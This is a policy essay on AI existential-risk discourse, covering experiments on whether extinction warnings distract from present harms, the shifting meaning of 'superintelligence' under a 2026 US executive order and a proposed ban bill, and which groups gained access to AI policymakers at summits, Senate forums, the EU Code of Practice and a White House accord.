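The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and probably explains the growth in worry as well. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, where they usually play risks down. Companies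 respond to present harms when their brands suffer, as Google did when it withdrew a biased image generator. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

They also deny that attention is a fixed quantity which one danger can gain only at another's expense. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data helps against present harms, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they call the argument "largely unsupported".

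One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so they have a stake in the debate. Their doubts about cause and effect are still well founded, particularly about investment. Later events have weakened their political evidence. Newsom signed SB 53, another bill about catastrophic risk, in September 2025. They cited President Biden's executive order because it covered bias and job losses, but Trump revoked it in the month their paper appeared. Neither event shows that anyone was distracted, but both show that evidence from late 2024 proves little about where governments were heading.

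Evidence that officials attended to both kinds of harm at once does not rule out displacement, because they might have done more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction. Testing this requires a comparison with people who never heard the warnings about extinction, which an experiment can provide for individuals.

### What frightening headlines did to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned each participant either to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had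 rewritten the real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who had just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

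The headlines about existential risk mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. They raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the rise in the third was smaller and statistically weak. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

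One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the probability of a result at least that large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third experiment, which was larger, found a small, statistically insignificant increase. Unlike the second, it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate every statement instead of one of each kind.

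The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its findings. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their study is still the best evidence available on the question, and it makes a large effect on individuals unlikely. But it only measured the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting. Years of coverage might work differently, by keeping some stories from reaching people at all.

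### Budgets and remits

A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about a biased benefits system, but institutions have limited time and staff. A two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a researcher who spends the year testing whether models help with pathogens cannot spend it testing them for discrimination. It is therefore more plausible that one concern displaces another in a ministry than in a person's mind, and the experiments studied only individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

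The British institute is a poor example of such an effect. Ministers removed bias from its remit, but they also added present-day crimes to it and disowned the doomsayers. National security concerns and pressure from Washington best explain the decision. The Bletchley summit is a better example because its organisers confined it to frontier AI. Even Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk, though they reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global problems, just as climate summits put warming ahead of air pollution.

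It is harder to say whether research on discrimination lost money, because that depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. The taskforce's first £100 million was new. If ministers found it only because they were alarmed about frontier models, then research on discrimination lost nothing it would have had, and for a while it gained a share. If they had already decided to spend that sum on AI and fear of catastrophe determined how, then the money for pathogen tests came at the expense of research on discrimination. Government grants and staff numbers for work on discrimination, before and after May 2023, would help to separate these possibilities, especially if countries whose leaders took up the extinction statement were compared with countries whose leaders ignored it.

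## How the word superintelligence changed meaning

In September 2026 President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence", at least for the American executive branch. People worried about human extinction had long used that word for machines that nobody had yet built.

### From a hypothetical mind to a company division

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known. He defined it as an intellect far beyond "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can do only one thing. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so an enhanced human brain could in principle qualify, though Bostrom expected AI to get there first. The definition also doesn't include danger, and Bostrom argued separately that superintelligence could be dangerous.

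In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues published *Governance of superintelligence* on OpenAI's website. They used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, and proposed an international inspectorate for them, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. They also asked governments to exempt models below a high capability threshold from this kind of regulation, and said the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. Distinguishing superintelligence from ordinary AI suited OpenAI, which sold ordinary AI, because the strictest rules would apply to something it didn't yet have. OpenAI kept this meaning when it announced its superalignment team that July, and wrote that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

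In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered Meta's AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. It would help people pursue their goals and be better friends, probably through devices such as smart glasses. Zuckerberg still used the word in its older sense when he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and would raise new safety concerns. But in promising it to everyone, he took for granted that people could direct a system that outclassed humanity, which Bostrom had treated as an open question. The division will also release products under the name "superintelligence", whether or not any of them outperforms people.

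### Defining something in order to ban it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which made no specific demand, this one had to identify what it would ban, and it described systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It began by praising AI tools for the health and prosperity they might bring. A signatory could therefore support most AI and oppose superintelligence without contradiction, provided readers understood these as two different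 things.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write the same distinction into law. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban covers an AI that does either of two things:

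- "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains"
- "has sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", including by overthrowing the federal government.

The first test is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system need only exceed human performance in most domains, rather than greatly exceed it in nearly all. The press release also leaves open whether "human" means an average person or the best expert, which could change when the ban applies by years. The second test depends only on how dangerous a system is, not on its general intelligence, so it might cover a specialised system that could design a pathogen capable of killing everyone.

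MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which dates the bill to 3 September, quotes a summary with an even broader definition. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing chatbots meet it. If both summaries are accurate, the sponsors narrowed the definition before formally introducing the bill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* dates the formal introduction to 23 September in the Senate and 24 September in the House.

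The bill would also pause development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in European law, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

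The newspaper said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the ban at the top of their agenda. They would have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January, and Trump could still veto it.

### The order of 29 September

Trump explained his preferred name in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly a week before he signed the order. He said the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that he later compared the old term to "fake news". He had also polled his followers on X, with "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence" among the options.

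The order's full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Executive agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". They don't have to change regulations, contracts or other documents already issued.

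The order gives opportunity as the reason. Its first section refers to "limitless opportunities" and to systems that "amplify human ingenuity", and does not mention risk, safety or control. The order also claims that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was new. This is doubtful because the scientists who coined the term in 1955 already hoped to make machines that would use language, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves.

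According to Hindustan Times, the White House had a more practical motive for adopting the word "superintelligence", which was to make AI more popular. Americans were angry about electricity prices and jobs, and in one poll 71% wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The 2023 guide for advocates, however, had rated "superintelligence" among the worst words for a general audience.

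The order's reason for the new name concerns "today's frontier systems", but its definition section applies the name to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that law as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages are junk. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* points out that existing technology can become "super intelligence" without gaining any new capability.

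The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a commentator's tracker, put the deadline at 28 November. There was no public sign of a proposal by the start of December, but this is weak evidence that Kratsios missed the deadline. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress could enact the definition. A definition limited to frontier systems would at least distinguish them from simpler software such as spam filters. But every capability in section 1 is a benefit, so a definition that follows it closely would not address systems that people cannot control.

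### One sentence with the new term

Suppose that an official wanted to publish this warning before the order:

> Artificial intelligence can help doctors, but superintelligence could escape human control.

After the order, the same official would have to write:

> Super Intelligence can help doctors, but superintelligence could escape human control.

"Super Intelligence" can now refer to any AI, including a hospital's scheduling software, while "superintelligence" refers to a machine that could disempower humanity. The two terms sound the same, and when a sentence contains both, a careful editor may assume that "superintelligence" is a mistake and change it to "Super Intelligence". The sentence would then describe one technology with a benefit and a risk, and lose the distinction between the AI that exists and a much stronger kind that might exist later. A demand to prohibit superintelligence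 would be distorted more, because it would become a demand to prohibit all AI, which few of its supporters want.

This confusion began before Trump signed anything. In the same speech to the General Assembly, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and that his government would not "rein it in". Casar replied the next day that superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump apparently meant the whole AI industry, while Casar meant the systems his bill would ban. Common Dreams thought Trump did not know that the word had a specific meaning. Casar's reply made the president's position sound more extreme than it probably was.

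The definitions give different answers for four kinds of system:

| | Bostrom, 2014 | Prohibition statement, 2025 | Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Executive order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | No | No | No | Yes |
| A specialised system able to design a pathogen that kills everyone | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| A system slightly better than people in most fields | No | No | Yes | Yes |
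| A system far better than everyone at nearly everything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the last "yes" under the executive order is slightly uncertain. The statutory definition refers to objectives that people define, but the system Bostrom feared might pursue goals that nobody intended. A court would probably still find that the definition covers it, because its makers would have given it some initial objective.

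### A dialogue with two names

The new term entered diplomacy four days before the order. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), though China also said it valued the United States' use of the new term.

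Under the American government's own definition of superintelligence, the American and Chinese names for the talks mean the same thing, so the difference between them is less serious than the ambiguity of *anquan*. Someone who knew only Bostrom's definition, however, would expect the American name to mean talks about machines that surpass humanity and the Chinese name to mean talks about AI in general. If either side wants to discuss superintelligence in that older sense, it will have to describe the subject some other way on the agenda.

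### How agencies complied

The order set no deadline for agencies to switch, so Inside the Suits argues that a page that still uses "AI" shows only how fast an agency is moving, not whether it is disobeying. Even on the page that carried The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about the new name, the menu still listed "Lead the World in AI" among the president's priorities.

A month later, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), most government websites had quietly adopted the new term. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was asking companies for "SI-powered" surveillance of detention facilities. But the Pentagon had used the old term to announce a project the day after the order, recent press releases from the health department showed no change, and the defence secretary said "AI" in an interview. The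 Federal Trade Commission was presumably trying to comply when it wrote "superintelligence" as one word, Bostrom's spelling, in a press release. It made the same mistake as the editor in the example, but in the other direction.

Other agencies went further than the order's list of documents. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applied the term to emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Space.com obtained a four-phase NASA schedule running into December, with at least one technical update that would break existing software connections.

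Agencies also interpreted the ban on acknowledging the old name in different ways. The National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they might see both terms, while NASA's instructions rule out transitional wording. These differences affect anyone searching federal records. Another legal note, Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, warns companies that a document that doesn't mention "artificial intelligence" may simply be using the new name. The renaming also makes word counts a poor way to study how officials discuss the danger. Uses of "super intelligence" in federal documents will rise steeply after September 2026, but most of the increase will come from agencies following the naming rule.

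### Whether companies followed

Companies are not required to use the term. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title on the day of the order, but the White House had chosen the title. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reports that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg use the new term. Zuckerberg's use is weak evidence of adoption, because he had put "superintelligence" in the name of his division more than a year earlier. Musk's use is better evidence, since he corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), though the setting may have prompted the correction. In the same weeks, OpenAI still wrote about "frontier AI" on its site and Anthropic warned investors about advanced "AI", so at least two leading companies had not switched in their own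 documents.

In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* reported that he gave no timetable and that the commission had not commented. According to the Straits Times, the commission's staff could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. If the rule survived, a company that wanted its prospectus to warn shareholders about machines far beyond human ability would have to use the same word the regulator required for all its current products.

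### Easier to raise, or harder to name

A president who talks about Super Intelligence at the United Nations might make the subject less embarrassing for others to discuss. Officials can hardly dismiss it as science fiction when the term is on their department's letterhead. In mid-October, Trump came close to expressing the older worry. According to the Kazakh outlet Kazpravda, he said at a rally in Arizona that someone needed to keep an eye on the technology because it might become "too super".

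That remark is about the best evidence that official use helps, but it is weak, since he might have said something similar under the old name. The timing of other events is evidence against a large effect. Before Trump signed the order, ControlAI and Alex Sobel were already using the word in Britain, and Sanders and Casar had unveiled their bill. The subject's higher profile has other explanations too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the poll grouped the two together, and many people who oppose a data centre are thinking of their electricity bills.

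There is better evidence of confusion. Trump and Casar used the same word for different things within a day of each other, and a federal agency mixed up the two spellings within weeks. The phrase "too super" also shows the difficulty, because a speaker who has given all AI the strongest available name needs another phrase for the kind that worries him. According to Mondaq's summary, Kratsios told the UN Security Council about testing models and about harmful uses of SI. Harmful use implies that a person is misusing the system, but a system nobody can control may do harm without being misused. But he might well have said the same about "AI", so the speech can't show that the new name removed anything.

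Officials can still write "loss of control" or, as Sanders and Casar do, "artificial superintelligence", and the order does not bind Congress, the states or the courts. Most executive officials seldom used "superintelligence" before 2026, preferring "frontier AI" and "catastrophic risk", so losing the word affects them little. The change mainly hurts campaigners and legislators who had found the word effective once they explained it. They now have to begin that explanation by setting aside the government's definition.

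The word may also become partisan, which Critch and Krueger listed among the ways that discussion of the risk could fail. Arnold & Porter report that Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new name to be "THE ENEMY". IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman and critic of the president, who said he would "immediately disregard" anything from a person who backed the term. These are posts by a few combative people, and there is no survey of how ordinary listeners react. But Bannon and Rice could sign the same statement in 2025 partly because "superintelligence" was not yet associated with either party.

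## Who gains access to government and summit discussions

Officials may describe AI risk differently because they have begun listening to different people. Guest lists, forum records and ministers' published diaries show who those people are. If this explains the change in language, companies and security specialists should have had better access than philosophers, trade unions or rights groups. Even that would not prove that they influenced officials, who can listen to advice without following it.

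### How people reach officials

Organisers invite most of the people who attend a summit or forum, and they tend to want names that other guests will recognise and people who will keep to the agenda. Lobbyists can choose their own subject, but they need enough staff to keep asking for meetings and to read every new draft. The three advisers who ran ControlAI's British campaign had to write to politicians who had never heard of them, a problem that well-known companies such as Google seldom have.

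Other people go to work for the government. Ian Hogarth wrote about "God-like AI" and soon afterward was leading Britain's taskforce. A legislator with a small staff may take on a fellow whose salary a foundation pays. The fellow has to help with whatever the office is doing that week, but can influence the wording of memos and bills in ways an outside guest cannot. Governments also ask specialists to draft texts, as the EU did for its Code of Practice. A drafter needs technical standing, months of time, and the ability to turn a worry into an instruction a company can follow.

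AI companies have a further advantage because they own the models that officials want to inspect. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Because developers can refuse, they have little need to argue for a place in the discussion.

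### The guest list at Bletchley Park

The British government kept its November 2023 AI Safety Summit small. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Matt Clifford, a leading organiser, said there would be around 100 attendees, divided roughly among cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. He said the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting.

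The UK government's official list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries: 27 governments besides the host, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 companies and related bodies, and 46 organisations from academia and civil society. Half of the companies and related bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter of protest, reproduced in Cantwell-Corn (2023), *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Cantwell-Corn's organisation, Connected by Data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event", too concerned with speculation about remote risks from systems "built by the very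 same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted ministers to hear from people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future dangers.

The list supports part of this complaint. It includes no trade union, although the union federations that signed the letter represent tens of millions of workers. Of the 46 entries under academia and civil society, 17 are universities or parts of universities, so there were far fewer campaigning groups than the heading suggests. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, complained of "a very few selected representatives from civil society". The government, by contrast, told the UK Parliament that an "unprecedented range of attendees" had taken part.

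But the government did invite critics. The official list includes Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which Cantwell-Corn names among the letter's supporters, as well as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute. By a rough classification, about six of the 46 organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, work mainly on extreme risks, and about six work mainly on rights and present harms. People worried about extinction therefore had no obvious majority among the campaigners. They benefited more from the agenda, which the organisers had limited to frontier AI, so a guest who wanted to discuss automated dismissals first had to explain how these were relevant to the summit.

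### Nine forums in the US Senate

Charles Schumer, then Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. At the first, Schumer said Congress needed help from people who build AI systems but also from sceptics, including those from labour and civil rights groups. Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests in total.

More than 65 senators attended the first Senate AI Insight Forum, whose guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Around 60% of the guests were public figures from well-known technology companies, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected that the industry could lobby Congress with nobody there to push back, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported. She exaggerated, because the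 guests also included three union presidents and the heads of two civil rights organisations.

The later forums were more balanced. After six of them, 44 of the 108 guests had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The mix depended on the subject. Unions sent five of the 15 guests to the workforce forum, but only one of the 21 to the national security forum, where most of the others came from technology or defence.

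A place at a forum also didn't guarantee much time to speak. The fourth forum lasted two hours and had sixteen guests, which left seven and a half minutes each if nobody else spoke. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, told Miller that she had no time to raise her hand again about discrimination in banking. Several people in the room said that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, spoke for a notable share of the session.

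The eighth forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by asking the 17 guests to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" for AGI in thirty seconds or less. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, gave a figure in the double digits and later said that any number in that region was unacceptably high. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question on the grounds that people are deciding what happens with AI, not forecasting the weather. His impression was that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. A financial interest doesn't always lead people to dismiss the risk, however. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sent someone to the forum, had signed the extinction statement in May.

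Participants could give a number in half a minute, but the written statements gave them more room to explain their reasoning. One of the fullest explanations of existential risk came from a sceptic. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, compared fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that CERN's particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Yet she gave the senators Bostrom's definition almost word for word, including the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and described how accidents, deliberate misuse or a breakdown of nuclear deterrence might each lead to such a loss. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would design tests for AGI and prepare a plan in case someone built it.

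Besides the four hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any part of the forum on doomsday scenarios, a small fraction of the September crowd.

In 2024 the four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap based on the forums. Its most specific goal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had finished its report two years before the forums began. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt was a guest at two of the forums, but his best opportunity to influence the roadmap was as the commission's chair.

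The senators asked committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. They also asked the committees, as a national security matter, to define AGI and estimate its likelihood and the size of its dangers. The senators only encouraged efforts to consult unions. Congress passed no general law on AI risk before its term ended.

### Two tracks for the European Code

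The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code of Practice, and about 1,000 participants gave feedback, according to Euronews (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, as BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. Having experts draft the code gave someone concerned about extinction direct influence over the text.

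Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024 (European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024)). The companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts who led the drafting. The Commission justified these workshops by pointing out that the Code was mainly addressed to these companies. In its call for participants, it promised to be open about the discussions, for instance by giving everyone the minutes.

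*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes how the arrangement worked. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and they relied on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops. About 350 other organisations could attend larger meetings, but had to submit their questions beforehand. Participants could vote for a question or react with an emoji, but they could not unmute themselves. The insiders said they never received the minutes of the company workshops. Civil society groups eventually got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

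Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the companies developing models. Both complaints could be accurate, because Google was comparing numbers of participants and the campaigners were comparing time with the drafters. There is also a reasonable case for the separate workshops, since people who write a rule about testing models should talk to the engineers who will carry it out, and the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. But neither point justifies withholding the minutes.

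Three outside consultants helped run the process, and all had links to companies the Code covers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read. A professor of public management whom the groups consulted thought the links could be politically problematic but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

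The most specific evidence that lobbying worked concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become a risk that companies could choose whether to assess, and the third draft did this. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters justified the change by arguing that developers cannot know everything that other firms will do with a general-purpose model, so those firms should answer for uses that violate people's rights. The order of events fits successful lobbying, but the drafters' argument is serious and may have persuaded them without any lobbying.

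The final version kept loss of control on the list of risks that companies must always assess but left fundamental rights off it, although companies must also look for other systemic risks. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told IAPP that model providers had obtained "important concessions", but that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on rights and copyright. A source at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted some measures on outside evaluation and risk, but had resisted those on copyright far more strongly.

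Shortly before the Code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, objected that the Commission had again given a few leading American companies privileged access. But those companies probably gained more influence from the Code being voluntary than from the workshops. A civil society participant told the investigators that it would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign. The drafters therefore needed their consent, and would have needed it even if every meeting had been open to everyone.

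### Six signatures at the White House

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 had a still narrower set of participants. Hindustan Times lists the six executives who signed it:

- Sundar Pichai of Google
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Greg Brockman of OpenAI
- Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

Under the accord, companies should look for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also monitor their models' alignment during training and after release, and prevent the models from unintentionally getting into other people's systems. That last commitment responds to the summer's break-ins, and it addresses the named risk closest to loss of control.

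Under the accord, each of the six companies is to have four layers of checks: its own controls, an internal team that tests whether they work, independent outside auditors or evaluators, and an independent board committee that reads the internal and external reports. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord contains no agreement on how fast to build more capable models.

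The accord gives nobody the power to enforce these steps. It sets no penalties or legal safety thresholds and creates no federal regulator, so an auditor who finds a serious fault can report it to the board but can't turn to anyone else to order a repair. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police". The accord does state that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

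The accord's outside audits resemble the evaluators that Amodei had asked for in his essay less than three weeks earlier. His access may have influenced the outcome, since he was at the White House. But Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and the break-ins gave every company a reason to offer some kind of check. The accord omits his more demanding request, for the industry to coordinate on its pace, even though he was there.

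Five days after the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work. It will deal with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations, Critical Infrastructure Providers, and Super Intelligence Companies", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The list is broader than the group that signed the accord and includes religious organisations, none of which were on the Bletchley guest list. It does not name scientists or trade unions, though a union might qualify as a public interest group.

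All four leaders of the force are federal officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and the others run the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and to his chief of staff. A church or consumer group may well get a meeting with these officials, but Trump has given the force the task of keeping America ahead in AI.

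### Ministers' meetings in Britain

Companies also meet ministers outside summits and accords. lgonza and a co-author used official transparency disclosures to count British ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They found at least 530, of which 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. At that department they counted 8.7 industry voices for every voice from outside industry. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held by everyone outside industry combined. ControlAI had no documented meeting at the department and about one in the rest of the government.

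Both authors belong to a group close to ControlAI, and these numbers make its recruitment of parliamentarians look more impressive. The disclosures are public, so someone without a stake could repeat the count, but until then, giving the ratio as 8.7 overstates its precision. The published totals also aren't quite consistent. If 28 voices came from outside industry, a ratio of 8.7 implies about 244 from industry and 272 in total, about 40 fewer than the department's 314 meetings. Some meetings may have fallen into neither group, or the authors may have counted voices and meetings differently.

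The ratio also depends on which meetings count as being about AI, because Google might meet a minister to discuss cloud contracts or a new office. But even if half of the industry meetings had nothing to do with AI and all the non-industry meetings did, the ratio would still be more than four to one, so the main finding is fairly robust.

As the paper notes, a large ratio does not show undue influence, because meeting companies is part of a technology minister's job. The disclosures leave out informal contacts and special advisers' meetings, so they probably understate everyone's access, though not necessarily in equal proportion. The ratio also does not measure how often ministers heard about extinction. An Anthropic executive counts as industry but might warn a minister about catastrophe, while a professor from outside industry might dismiss the idea.

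### Advisers paid by philanthropists

Some critics think the people worried about existential risk are the ones whose access was bought. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German organisation close to the liberal Free Democratic Party, argues in *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that the discussion "did not arise organically". Billionaires including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the now-convicted Sam Bankman-Fried put hundreds of millions of dollars into organisations that study these risks. According to the foundation, this money influenced research, public debate and political decisions, and California's SB 1047 is perhaps the best example. The foundation asks for more openness about who pays for the research and who advises politicians.

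Philanthropy helped some people get into the discussion. Open Philanthropy, which is funded largely by Moskovitz's fortune, was itself on the guest list for the Bletchley summit. Bostrom had published the existential risk argument before Facebook, the source of that fortune, was founded, so donors didn't invent the argument and may only have hired people who already believed it. Their funding can still affect policy, because officials will meet more people who hold a view if donors pay those people to work on it full time.

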